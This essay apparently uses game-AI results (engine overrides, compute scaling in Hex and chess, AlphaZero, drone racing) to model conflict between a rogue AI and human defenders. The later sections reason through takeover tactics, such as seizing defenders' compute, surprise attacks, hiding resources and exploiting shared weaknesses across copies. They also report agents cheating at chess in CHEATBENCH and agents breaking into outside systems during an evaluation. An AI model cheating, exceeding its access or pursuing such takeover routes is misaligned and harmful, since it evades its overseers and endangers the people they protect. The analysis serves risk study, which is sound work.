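Here h is the chance that the human's override is right, and p is the chance that the program was right in those same cases. The program's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A human who is much worse than the program on average can therefore still improve the results by overriding it only where it tends to fail, while overrides elsewhere can make the results worse even if the human is excellent.

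In the earlier model of a drawn chess game, a defender must find 40 drawing moves in a row, and a program that is right on 99 per cent of moves draws 67 per cent of its games against a perfect opponent. A grandmaster then joins the program and overrides 5 per cent of its moves, mostly in difficult positions. The grandmaster finds a drawing move in 80 per cent of these cases, which is good for a human, but the program would have found one in 96 per cent. The gain in accuracy per move is 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.96), or −0.8 percentage points.

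| Human partner | Moves overridden | Human right there | Program right there | Team right overall | Chance of drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | – | 99% | 67% |
| Strong grandmaster | 5% | 80% | 96% | 98.2% | 48% |
| Specialist in one weakness | 0.5% | 90% | 20% | 99.35% | 77% |

The grandmaster's help makes the team about 80 rating points weaker than the program alone. The specialist in the last row overrides the program on only one move in 200 but improves the result, because the program is usually wrong in those cases.

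As engines become more accurate, overriding them helps in fewer positions, and those positions are harder for the human to recognise. When a human and a very accurate program disagree, the program is usually right, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to override it. The human needs specific evidence that the program is wrong.

Operating the program can also hurt a team's results. Nickel lists the time people lose managing the analysis and the mistakes they make entering moves and reading the engine's output. An engine playing alone also uses all of the opponent's thinking time to continue its analysis. A human partner who never overrides a move can therefore still lose points for the team against a good engine.

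Edwards avoided most of the risk of overriding the engine by suggesting a move that it could check. If the engine had refuted his bishop move, he would have lost only some time. This works when a program misses a good idea but rates it highly once someone suggests it. Kasparov praised the two amateurs for something similar, and correspondence players have plenty of time for it. In a blitz game, the time lost checking a bad suggestion may outweigh the benefit of an occasional good one.

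### Experiments outside chess

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compares each human–AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse, but they did better where the human alone outperformed the AI. We might expect this from the override formula, since a human who is better at the task is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

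This standard is stricter than asking whether AI helps people. A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time might reach 80 per cent by using a program that is right 90 per cent of the time. The program has helped the doctor, but using the program alone would be more accurate. The average covers many tasks and ways of working together, so it doesn't show that every combination fails.

The *PokerSkill* results of 2026 also fit this pattern. Experienced players helped GPT-5.5 by supplying rules in advance, and did not override its individual decisions. GPT-5.5 plays poker far below the level of specialised programs, so the players still had plenty to add. The same rules would probably add little to a program such as Libratus.

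### What a Go player can add

Go is still a clear case where a human can correct a superhuman program. Pelrine told the Financial Times that the program he beat did not notice the danger even when he had nearly completed the encirclement, though a human would easily have seen it (relayed in a 2025 forum thread, *Can Humans Evolve to Beat the Engines*). A human partner who knows the cyclic attack could watch for a ring and capture the stones inside it in time.

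Here the human would have to override the program, because suggesting the move might not be enough. KataGo usually rates its win as almost certain until it is too late, so its evaluation gives no reason to accept the human's warning. The human has to trust their own judgement over a program that plays better than they do in almost every other situation.

A human partner could save KataGo's game with a single correct override, but only if they recognised the weakness being exploited. A partner who had learned about rings might still miss the gift attack, which depends on an unusual rule about repeated positions. Against an opponent who sets no such traps, the partner would do best to leave every move to KataGo.

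## Matches between unequal programs as a model of conflict between AI systems

A person using one program against another usually does best by leaving most decisions to their own program, so the game becomes a contest between programs. A conflict between a rogue AI and people who have their own AI systems might develop the same way. One program may have more computing power than the other, or a method that plays better with the same amount. Researchers have measured how much each advantage helps in games.

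### Computing power in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two opposite sides, and there are no draws. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of them during training and rated these from about 700 million games. Jones then used the best version for each amount of training compute (the total calculation used in training) to measure how strong a program could become with that amount.

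With very small amounts of compute, the programs still played at random. Above a certain point, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 rating points. The gains stopped when the programs reached perfect play. Jones confirmed this by matching the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards. Each extra row on the board raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

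Jones's rule of thumb is that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. The measured slope is slightly steeper, at 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. That is 150 points per doubling, or a win rate of 70 per cent.

The rule matches a simple lottery. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If A draws two numbers and B draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two times in three. Jones wondered whether a program's compute might similarly determine how many strategies it can choose from, but accepted that the resemblance could be a coincidence, and results from other games suggest that it was.

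### Smaller gains in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of getting five in a row in which players also rotate parts of the board. In both games, a tenfold increase in training compute added only about 220 points. They express the relationship as:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + (B's compute / A's compute)^α)

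The exponent α is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. It is 0.55 in these two games, so a program with twice its opponent's compute scores 59 per cent. In the lottery α is exactly 1, and Neumann and Gros calculate about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data. They don't know why α is so much higher in Hex. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider.

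The Connect Four networks also stopped improving with size once they came within ten points of a program that plays the game perfectly.

More resources can make a program worse. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that networks above a certain size became weaker at checkers and at Oware, a traditional African board game. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline there can't be explained by the networks having reached perfect play. The proposed explanation is that games of both kinds tend to end in the same few positions, which therefore appear very often in training. The larger networks learned these unimportant endings better and the important early positions less well.

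### Thinking time in chess

In chess, the gains from thinking time shrink well before a program reaches perfect play. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program from scratch in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, rented for $43.20, and then rated it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over previous row |
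|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating could be off by about 50 points. The two largest searches also followed several lines at once to save time, which can weaken play a little, so the true gains may shrink slightly less than they do in the table.

A program with a better network can play as well with far less search. Braun also trained a network about one-thirteenth the size of the full one to imitate it. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network was rated 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000 searches.

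Stockfish's gains from extra computing shrink in the same way. *Useful data*, a collection of the project's own measurements, reports a match in which one copy had about eight minutes per game and the other had one. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo points, or 73 for each doubling of time. Running Stockfish on eight processor threads instead of one added 327 points in ten-second games but only 179 in one-minute games.

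The same collection compares Stockfish 17, from 2024, with Stockfish 14, from 2021. The older version needed about six times as much time to match the newer one in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as much in one-minute games. But with equal time and balanced openings, the newer version's lead fell from 108 points in the ten-second games to 72 in the one-minute games. In slower games, the better method gave a smaller lead but took more extra computing power to match, because extra computing power added fewer points.

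Ratings from 2026 show the same decline over a longer period. Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 10, released in 2018, by 424 points at its fastest time control and 272 at its slowest. These ratings come from a different pool of opponents than Braun's, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish tested a new method against the best version of an old one. In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none (Klein, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*). Critics complained about Stockfish's set-up, including a fixed limit of one minute per move, which prevented it from saving time for difficult positions.

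DeepMind answered most of these complaints in a 1,000-game match in early 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, with tables of solved endgames and more memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

The final score was 574.5–425.5, or about 57 per cent for AlphaZero, which corresponds to a lead of only 52 rating points. Yet AlphaZero was clearly the stronger program, because it won 155 of the 161 games that weren't drawn. If every draw had been replayed until one program won, AlphaZero would have won about 96 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 565 points. In shogi (Japanese chess), where draws are much less common, it won 91 per cent of its games against the champion program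 Elmo.

DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, although it then examined only about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much time. AlphaZero's method therefore made up for having somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's thinking time. But a handicap of that size erased only a 52-point lead, so a tenfold change in time was equivalent to roughly 35 to 52 points.

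A rematch can't settle all of the dispute over conditions. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's neural-network chips, which Stockfish couldn't use, and there is no agreed way to decide how many ordinary processor cores would be a fair match for them. AlphaZero had also used 5,000 of Google's chips for about nine hours to generate its training games. In Hex, Jones found that a program trained with ten times the compute could play as well with about a fifteenth of the search. So a program that wins with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time may have used far more computing power in total.

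DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero beat both, though the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White. ChessBase notes that DeepMind published only 210 of the 1,000 games in the main match.

### Four times the computing power

Suppose programs A and B use the same method, but A has four times B's compute. In Hex, A's lead is 500 × log₁₀(4), or about 301 points, which gives an expected score of 85 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with the other slopes. The first two rows cover compute used in training, and the next three cover search or time during play.

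| Source of the slope | Points per tenfold increase | A's lead | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 301 | 85% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 132 | 68% |
| Stockfish, one minute against eight | 241 | 145 | 70% |
| Braun's program, last tenfold increase | 137 | 82 | 62% |
| AlphaZero, three-hour games | 35–52 | 21–31 | 53–54% |
| Perfect play | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The slope matters even more for decisive dominance. To reach an expected score of 99 per cent, A would need about 40 times B's compute at the Hex slope, about 4,250 times at the Connect Four slope, and about 670,000 times at the slope of Braun's last increase. A would need even more if the gains shrank further.

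### Holding off a stronger system

The argument that weaker AI systems could defend against a stronger one starts from the objection that a person can run a second chess program against the first. If a rogue AI had a better method but far less compute, its opponents could make up the difference by running weaker systems with more compute, as Stockfish did with a thirty-to-one advantage.

Suppose a rogue system gets ten times as much out of each unit of compute as the defenders do, but the defenders have forty times as much compute. The defenders then have an effective lead of four to one. Their expected score, shown in the last column of the table, is 85 per cent at the Hex slope and 62 per cent at the slope of Braun's last increase.

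When extra compute adds little to a side's score, the weaker side benefits, but the stronger side also struggles to make itself safe. Defenders with a fourfold lead in compute and a score of 62 per cent could easily lose a single decisive conflict, and they might still be at risk after buying ten times more compute.

The meaning of a draw also matters. If a draw leaves the defenders unharmed, a somewhat weaker side can do well, as Stockfish avoided defeat in 84.5 per cent of its games against AlphaZero. But if another attack follows every draw, Stockfish's chance of going undefeated falls to 51 per cent over four games and 19 per cent over ten.

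### What AI systems could do that game programs can't

AI systems could copy each other's methods, which would help whichever side is behind and shorten any lead that comes from better methods. Stockfish's developers gave it a neural network in version 12, less than two years after the full AlphaZero results appeared, and it gained 174 rating points over the previous version in fast games from unbalanced openings. A side that stole a finished network could catch up much faster.

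A chess program can't take over its opponent's processors, but a rogue AI might be able to. If the defenders have ten units of compute and the rogue AI has one, it can match them by seizing only 4.5 of theirs, so their extra compute protects them only if they can keep control of it.

Two AI systems could also bargain or merge instead of fighting. In chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so there is nothing to bargain over. But a war can destroy part of what both sides want, so both can gain by avoiding it. Suppose what they want is worth 100 in total, A would win a war 85 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. By fighting, A can expect 68 and B can expect 12. Any peaceful division that gives A between 68 and 88 is better for both than war. However, people who rely on B for protection might get nothing from that deal, and B's strength would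 not help them if B preferred the deal to defending them.

Jones had each program move first in half the games, which cancelled the advantage of starting. In a real conflict, each side may not get a turn, and one system might attack before the other knows there is a fight. If the defenders had four times the attacker's compute, a surprise attack that disabled three-quarters of it would leave the two sides with equal compute.

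Running more copies of an AI system adds computing power but does not necessarily protect it better against attack. The ring attack in Go worked against several programs, and AI systems trained in similar ways may also share weaknesses. An attacker that found a way to disable one copy could use the same method against all the others.

Finally, the programs in these matches did not change and had fixed resources, whereas a lead in a real conflict might grow. Suppose the two sides start with equally good methods and the defenders have ten times the compute, but the rogue system's method doubles in efficiency every month relative to theirs. The defenders lose their lead after a little over three months, and after six months the rogue system has an advantage of more than six to one in compute adjusted for efficiency. The defenders would have the best chance if they acted at the start, but they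 might not yet know that they were in a conflict.

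## What carries over from closed games to open-ended conflict

Programs became superhuman at chess, Go and poker under conditions that don't exist in any war or struggle for power. They had an exact simulator, fixed rules and a clear reward, and they could play millions of practice games for little more than the cost of the computing. They usually started level with their opponents, and both sides could only make legal moves. Without these conditions, the more skilled side would lose some of its advantage, but the weaker side would also be less protected.

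### Planning without an exact simulator

AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, but DeepMind gave it the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that its search used the rules to work out the position after a series of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. AlphaZero could therefore calculate exactly where the pieces would stand after ten moves, even if it misjudged who would be winning.

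Nobody planning a real attack has a simulator like that. Suppose a planner's model of the world predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will predict every step of a ten-step plan correctly 60 per cent of the time, and every step of a forty-step plan only 13 per cent of the time. These errors hurt a side that wins by looking far ahead more than they hurt a side that hardly plans, which favours the weaker side. But building an accurate model is also a skill. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step predicts the whole forty-step plan correctly 67 per cent of the time.

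DeepMind's later program MuZero had to learn its own simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. The second predicts how a move will change those numbers and what reward it will bring. The third estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. MuZero searches by trying out moves inside this learned model. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as they lead to good predictions of rewards, results and strong moves.

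MuZero matched AlphaZero's level at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model still worked well when the program searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. So a program can plan at a superhuman level without anyone writing down the rules for it.

Planning helped less in a set of 57 Atari video games than in Go. MuZero achieved the best results of any program at the time, but searching more than about 100 imagined sequences before each move brought no further improvement. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. Real conflicts normally involve chance and hidden information, but MuZero's model assumed that each action has one definite result, and the method didn't directly address hidden information, such as opponents' cards in poker.

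MuZero also practised in the actual games. It replaced the rules with a learned model only inside its search, while the real rules still decided what happened in its training games and which moves it could choose from. Its results therefore show that a program can learn how an unfamiliar world works from a huge amount of reliable feedback, but not that it could learn this from only a little.

### Practice games

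AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,400 per second. Someone who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero's losses did it no harm, and its training used each one to improve its play.

Armies hold exercises and an AI could run simulations, but neither can fight the actual conflict millions of times beforehand. This is a serious problem for any system that needs as many games to learn as AlphaZero did. But it also deprives people of their best method against superhuman programs, since the successful attacks on KataGo came from long practice against a program that didn't change.

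A program can need less practice if it spends more computation on each game. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a version of MuZero that searched positions from its old Atari games again with its improved network and learned from the better answers. It used 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play. Its median score was 731 per cent of the human testers' level, while three earlier programs with the same amount of play scored between 192 and 431 per cent.

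The main version of MuZero reached 2,041 per cent, but it played a hundred times as much. More computation therefore replaced only some of the experience. Even 39 days of practice at a single game is far more than anyone gets at a conflict that happens once.

### Unknown rules

Chess players know every legal move and can't invent new ones, but in a war, one side may introduce a weapon or tactic the other has never seen. Both sides also have to learn during the war what works and how the other will respond.

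ARC-AGI-3 tests learning under unfamiliar rules. It consists of small video games without instructions, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the player must discover both the rules and the goals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed it to be easy for humans and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a player has to explore, plan, remember and work out what to aim for.

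*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score based on how many actions a player takes, including those spent finding out how a game works as well as those spent winning it. Each completed level earns a score relative to a human baseline, from 0 per cent for a very inefficient solution to 115 per cent for one that beats the baseline. The final score is an average over all the games and can't exceed 100 per cent. A system that finished every level could still score well below 100 per cent if it wasted many actions.

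When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up, which is the fair comparison. It scored 99.9 per cent on another set-up with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

The argument that unfamiliar rules would protect humans was reasonable at the time of the release, but it is much weaker now. However, the games are small and closed, and each has a solution that people can find. A wasted action only lowers the score, whereas a failed experiment in a real conflict might use up scarce resources or warn the opponent. The scores are therefore better evidence of how quickly a model can learn new rules than of whether it could learn them while someone was trying to stop it.

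### Hidden information

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange their armies and try to capture each other's flag. Neither can see how strong the opponent's pieces are, so players bluff and have to infer each piece's strength. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at about 10^535.

Stratego has far too many possible hidden arrangements of pieces for existing search methods. DeepMind's program DeepNash therefore learned by self-play to approximate equilibrium play and chose its moves without searching ahead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. It ranked third among the human players on the online platform Gravon, so it was not clearly superhuman.

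A more recent program has surpassed the best humans at Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it for seven days on four graphics processors and rewarded it only for wins (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. It then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

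Those scores are 74 and 64 per cent, which correspond to rating leads of about 180 and 100 points. The program is clearly better than both players, but each won more than a quarter of their games against it. The best chess engines are much further ahead of humans. We can't tell how much of this difference comes from hidden information, because the Generals.io program is new and further training might widen its lead. The program also had an exact simulator of the game, which Straka and colleagues say can run over 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor.

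Hidden information can still help the cleverer side in a real conflict. titotal's odds games showed that enough extra material beats skill, but titotal acknowledges that secrecy, invention and deception could make intelligence more valuable outside chess.

In a simple example, an attacker can strike one of two sites and a defender can guard only one. If neither can predict the other, the attack succeeds half the time. An attacker who correctly predicts the defender's choice 80 per cent of the time succeeds equally often. But a defender who chooses by tossing a coin is impossible to predict, so even a very clever attacker succeeds only half the time.

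Flipping a coin to choose which site to guard protects only the sites the defender knows about. An attacker who discovers a third way in that the defender has never considered can succeed every time. Acting randomly can therefore keep the weaker side from being outguessed among known options, but it doesn't protect against options that only the stronger side has discovered. Board games have a fixed list of moves, so we can learn very little from their results about how large an advantage discovering new options would give.

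### The simulated dogfights of 2020

In August 2020, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighter jets. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), a program from the small company Heron Systems defeated programs from seven other companies. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

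The pilot, call sign Banger, flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. He had watched the program's earlier fights and tried to evade its attacks, but Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that he never fired a shot. In the last fight he used hard turns to gain some distance from the other plane, but Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that this only delayed his defeat.

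Five wins alone would be weak evidence of decisive dominance, since a pilot with a 30 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose all five about 17 per cent of the time. But the losing pilot never got a shot, which makes such a small gap much less likely. The program could still be beaten, since other programs shot it down 16 times during the contest, though it shot them down 213 times.

The simulation gave the programs advantages they would not have in a real fight. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the winning program had perfect information about both aircraft, which let it make full use of its precise control. AlphaStar had a similar advantage in its first StarCraft matches.

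*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) presents the program that came second in the trials and also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors 5–0. The simulator gave the program the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health without any sensor error, and the program could adjust its controls 50 times per second. It didn't have to fire anything, because it damaged the opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone in front of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away.

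The simulator also rewarded only damage to the opponent, which a program that starts out flying badly may never inflict. Pope and colleagues therefore took advice from fighter pilots and added rewards for getting behind the opponent, closing the distance and staying above the minimum altitude. They trained three networks with different styles, each for up to a month, and a fourth that chose among them ten times per second.

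The program's skill therefore depended partly on people who already knew what good flying looks like. In a new kind of conflict, there might be no such experts and no agreement on what counts as progress. This makes it harder to train a system specifically for that conflict, which tends to favour the weaker side. The problem matters less for a system that has already learned to pursue many kinds of goals and can set its own intermediate ones.

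Human pilots noticed that Heron's program flew almost straight at its opponents, which would break the safety rules of a real training flight. A program that has lost thousands of simulated planes may take risks that a pilot who could die would avoid. Those risks can be an advantage in a real fight if the program's owners accept the losses, but not if they can't replace the plane.

The contest was a preliminary to a larger DARPA programme that, according to Pope and colleagues, ended in live flights with full-size aircraft. The 2020 scores can't be used to predict how well a program would do in such flights, because the simulation had no sensor errors and its weapons could not miss.

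### Races between real drones

Drone racing tests programs in the physical world. Human pilots steer small drones through a course of gates while watching video from their drones' cameras.

In June 2022, a program raced a drone against three champion pilots in Zurich. The pilots had a week to practise on the course, and the program was faster than all of them. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) notes that cameras around the arena tracked the program's drone almost perfectly, and that the program could react with less delay than the pilots. It also flew a shorter path, closer to the edges of the gates.

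Another 2022 program, Swift, navigated with an onboard camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won several head-to-head races against champions and set the fastest time. But its developers still used an external tracking system to train it.

The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed this help. They provided the drones, each with a single camera and motion sensors, banned all outside tracking, and didn't let the teams measure the course precisely. The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. Bahnam and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology, used MonoRace to win the time trial for programs and then entered a knockout contest against human pilots.

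| Round | MonoRace's time | Human opponent | Opponent's time in this race | Opponent's times in other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent | did not finish | – |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian | did not finish | 24.07 s, 19.71 s |
| Final | did not finish | Yuki | did not finish | 23.06 s, 20.74 s |

MonoRace won the contest, although the organisers' results show no finishing time for either side in the final. None of its human opponents completed a race against it. Perhaps they took more risks because they knew they couldn't keep up otherwise, but three races are too few to tell. The lap times are better evidence of MonoRace's superiority, since its semi-final time was about three seconds faster than any of these pilots' times in the knockout races.

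MonoRace had learned to steer in an inexact simulator. For most of its networks, the developers randomly varied properties such as the drone's drag and motor strength by 40 per cent or more, so that each network learned to fly many slightly different drones and the real one was just another variation. Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision.

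This method can also help in other situations where a simulator is only roughly right, but developers need to know which things might vary and by about how much. An opponent's unforeseen action would fall outside that range.

MonoRace was fast but not very reliable. Its most dependable network completed 88.4 per cent of 43 flights, and the faster networks were more likely to crash. Most failures involved faulty hardware or unfinished development, so a mature version would probably do better. At 88.4 per cent, a drone would finish three races in a row only 69 per cent of the time. A side that had to win three separate engagements would have the same problem, however fast it was.

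MonoRace also did worse when other drones got in the way. In a race between four programs flying at once, it came third, though it was more than twice as fast as the slowest drones. Its developers had not taught it to avoid collisions. *On Your Own* (2025) lists races that mix humans and robots and better transfer from simulation to reality among the problems researchers still have to solve.

These difficulties may not last long. The top speed at the first autonomous drone competition, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second. By 2025 MonoRace reached about 28 metres per second (100 kilometres per hour). In full-size car racing, the best autonomous teams of 2024 were 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, but *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) describes a drastic improvement in lap times the following season. The physical world delayed superhuman performance in racing, but evidence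 that it permanently limits machines to the human level is lacking.

### Unequal starts

A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. This favours humans, and odds chess shows that a large enough handicap can decide the result.

A chess player can see exactly how much material each side has, but in a real conflict, an AI could hide its resources and gather more before anyone opposed it. People's greater starting resources help only if people use them before the AI catches up.

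### Leaving the board

The rules of chess protect the weaker player. Stockfish can only output moves, so it can't bribe its opponent, steal a rook or look up the answers. More general systems have other options. In some tests, researchers told language models to win at chess, and the models altered the game instead of playing it.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a less drastic kind of cheating. The researchers asked AI agents to win chess or Go games against another model, starting from a favourable position. The agents could find a file that revealed how to reach a strong engine, and any attempt to use the engine counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried, GPT-6 Astra tried in 25 per cent of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82 per cent and Grok 4.7 in all of them.

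The wording of a task can greatly change how often agents use a chess engine instead of relying on their own play. In a replication of another chess test, Phan and colleagues first asked the agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model could do by its own play. The instructions did not make clear whether the agents were allowed to use an available chess engine. GPT-6 Astra used it in 90 per cent of 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 per cent. When the instructions asked them to show their ability against other players, the rates fell to 15 per cent and zero.

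An agent with an impossible task may conclude that it is supposed to use the engine, so the 90 per cent doesn't measure a general willingness to cheat. But cheating also matters most in this situation, because a player who can't win by the rules has much more reason to cheat than one who is winning fairly.

Better models were also better at finding ways to cheat. On four other kinds of task, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than newer models did, and used a smaller share of those they found. When explicitly told not to cheat, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped cheating at chess, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87 per cent of its games.

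The same behaviour has had consequences outside tests. Phan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents, during a 2026 evaluation with reduced safeguards, broke into research infrastructure and then into a separate company's systems. OpenAI said the pursuit of a high score contributed. The agents had treated the computer systems around their task as something they could use.

People can also act outside the game. A person losing to a chess program can switch it off, ask a friend for help or start a second program. Humans currently control the electricity, the buildings and the law, which gives them far more options than any AI has. But an AI that understands computer systems better than its operators may find ways out that they don't know to block. So the freedom to break the rules favours the side that controls more of the surroundings and the side that understands them better, and these could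 be different sides.

### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Being cleverer may help less in the world than in games, for several reasons. One is that some events are too unstable to predict far ahead. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more days.

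Something similar happened in the simulated dogfights, where Pope and colleagues found that the same network's outputs differed by about a millionth on different hardware. After many steps at 50 steps per second, two fights that started from the same position on different hardware had diverged, and sometimes one ended in a win and the other in a loss. No planner could have predicted such a result from the starting position without knowing which hardware would run the program.

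However, a skilled side can sometimes react instead of predicting. The drone in Abu Dhabi couldn't calculate its whole flight in advance, but it could correct its course 500 times per second. Unpredictability limits long plans more than quick reactions, so it does less to protect a weaker opponent who is also slower.

Physical experiments take time, which sets another limit. Suppose people need ten months to develop a weapon, two spent thinking and eight waiting for test results. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need eight months to run the same tests, or four if its better understanding let it skip half of them.

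In MuZero's Atari results, extra thinking replaced a good deal of practice, but the version with more practice still did much better. This supports a position between that of people who expect intelligence to matter enormously, who generally think a superhuman mind could skip most experiments, and that of sceptics, who think it would need nearly all of them. Atari games are simpler than biology or weapons research, so these results can't settle how many experiments an AI could skip in those fields.

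Physical limits also apply to both sides. A truck carries the same load whoever planned its route, and a factory can't make parts from materials it doesn't have. Cleverness can improve the route and the design, but the gains shrink as these approach the best possible. The closest parallel in games is two engines that draw almost every game because both are near the upper limit of skill. Nobody knows how close human planning is to such a limit in war or politics, but the large differences between good and bad human strategists suggest it isn't very close.

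### Whether an AI needs to be good at everything

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an AI might win a fight for control of the future without being better than humans at everything. It is responding to the argument that AI systems can't be dangerous while they still fail at things humans find easy. Stockfish beats every human, even though beginners can see that it misjudges certain positions. In one example, Black has an unbreakable fortress, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. It scores the position as a draw only when its search reaches the point where the rules end the game. Leela does no better on such positions.

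According to a reader of the article, Stockfish still has this weakness because code for recognising fortresses has not won enough extra games to justify the added complexity. Its developers accept a change only if the new version does well enough in games against the old one. The reader thinks someone could fix the problem fairly easily, but the engine would become slightly weaker. The article's author suspects a deeper flaw, because humans can also solve some puzzles hundreds of moves long in which the engine fails to find the solution among the alternatives.

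A program can indeed be dominant without being perfect, but the harm a weakness does depends on how often an opponent can bring it about. If Stockfish misplayed one kind of position that came up in 1 per cent of games, it would lose at most 1 per cent of its points that way, but it could lose half its points if an opponent could steer half of all games into such a position. Humans can seldom build a fortress against Stockfish, whereas Pelrine could build a ring against KataGo almost at will. He also knew about the weakness beforehand, which people facing an AI in a first conflict might not.

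Chess also demands only one ability. An AI trying to gain power might have to write software, persuade people, move money and run machines, and it might be bad at some of these. If its plan needed ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would work only 35 per cent of the time, so its weakest abilities would matter a great deal.

If the AI could instead choose among ten plans and needed only one to work, a 20 per cent chance for each would give it an 89 per cent chance overall. It could also avoid plans that relied on things it was bad at. The 89 per cent figure assumes that the plans fail independently and that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, which is doubtful when opponents are watching for a first attempt. Whether Stockfish is a good model for a dangerous AI therefore depends largely on whether gaining power is more like the first case or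 the second.
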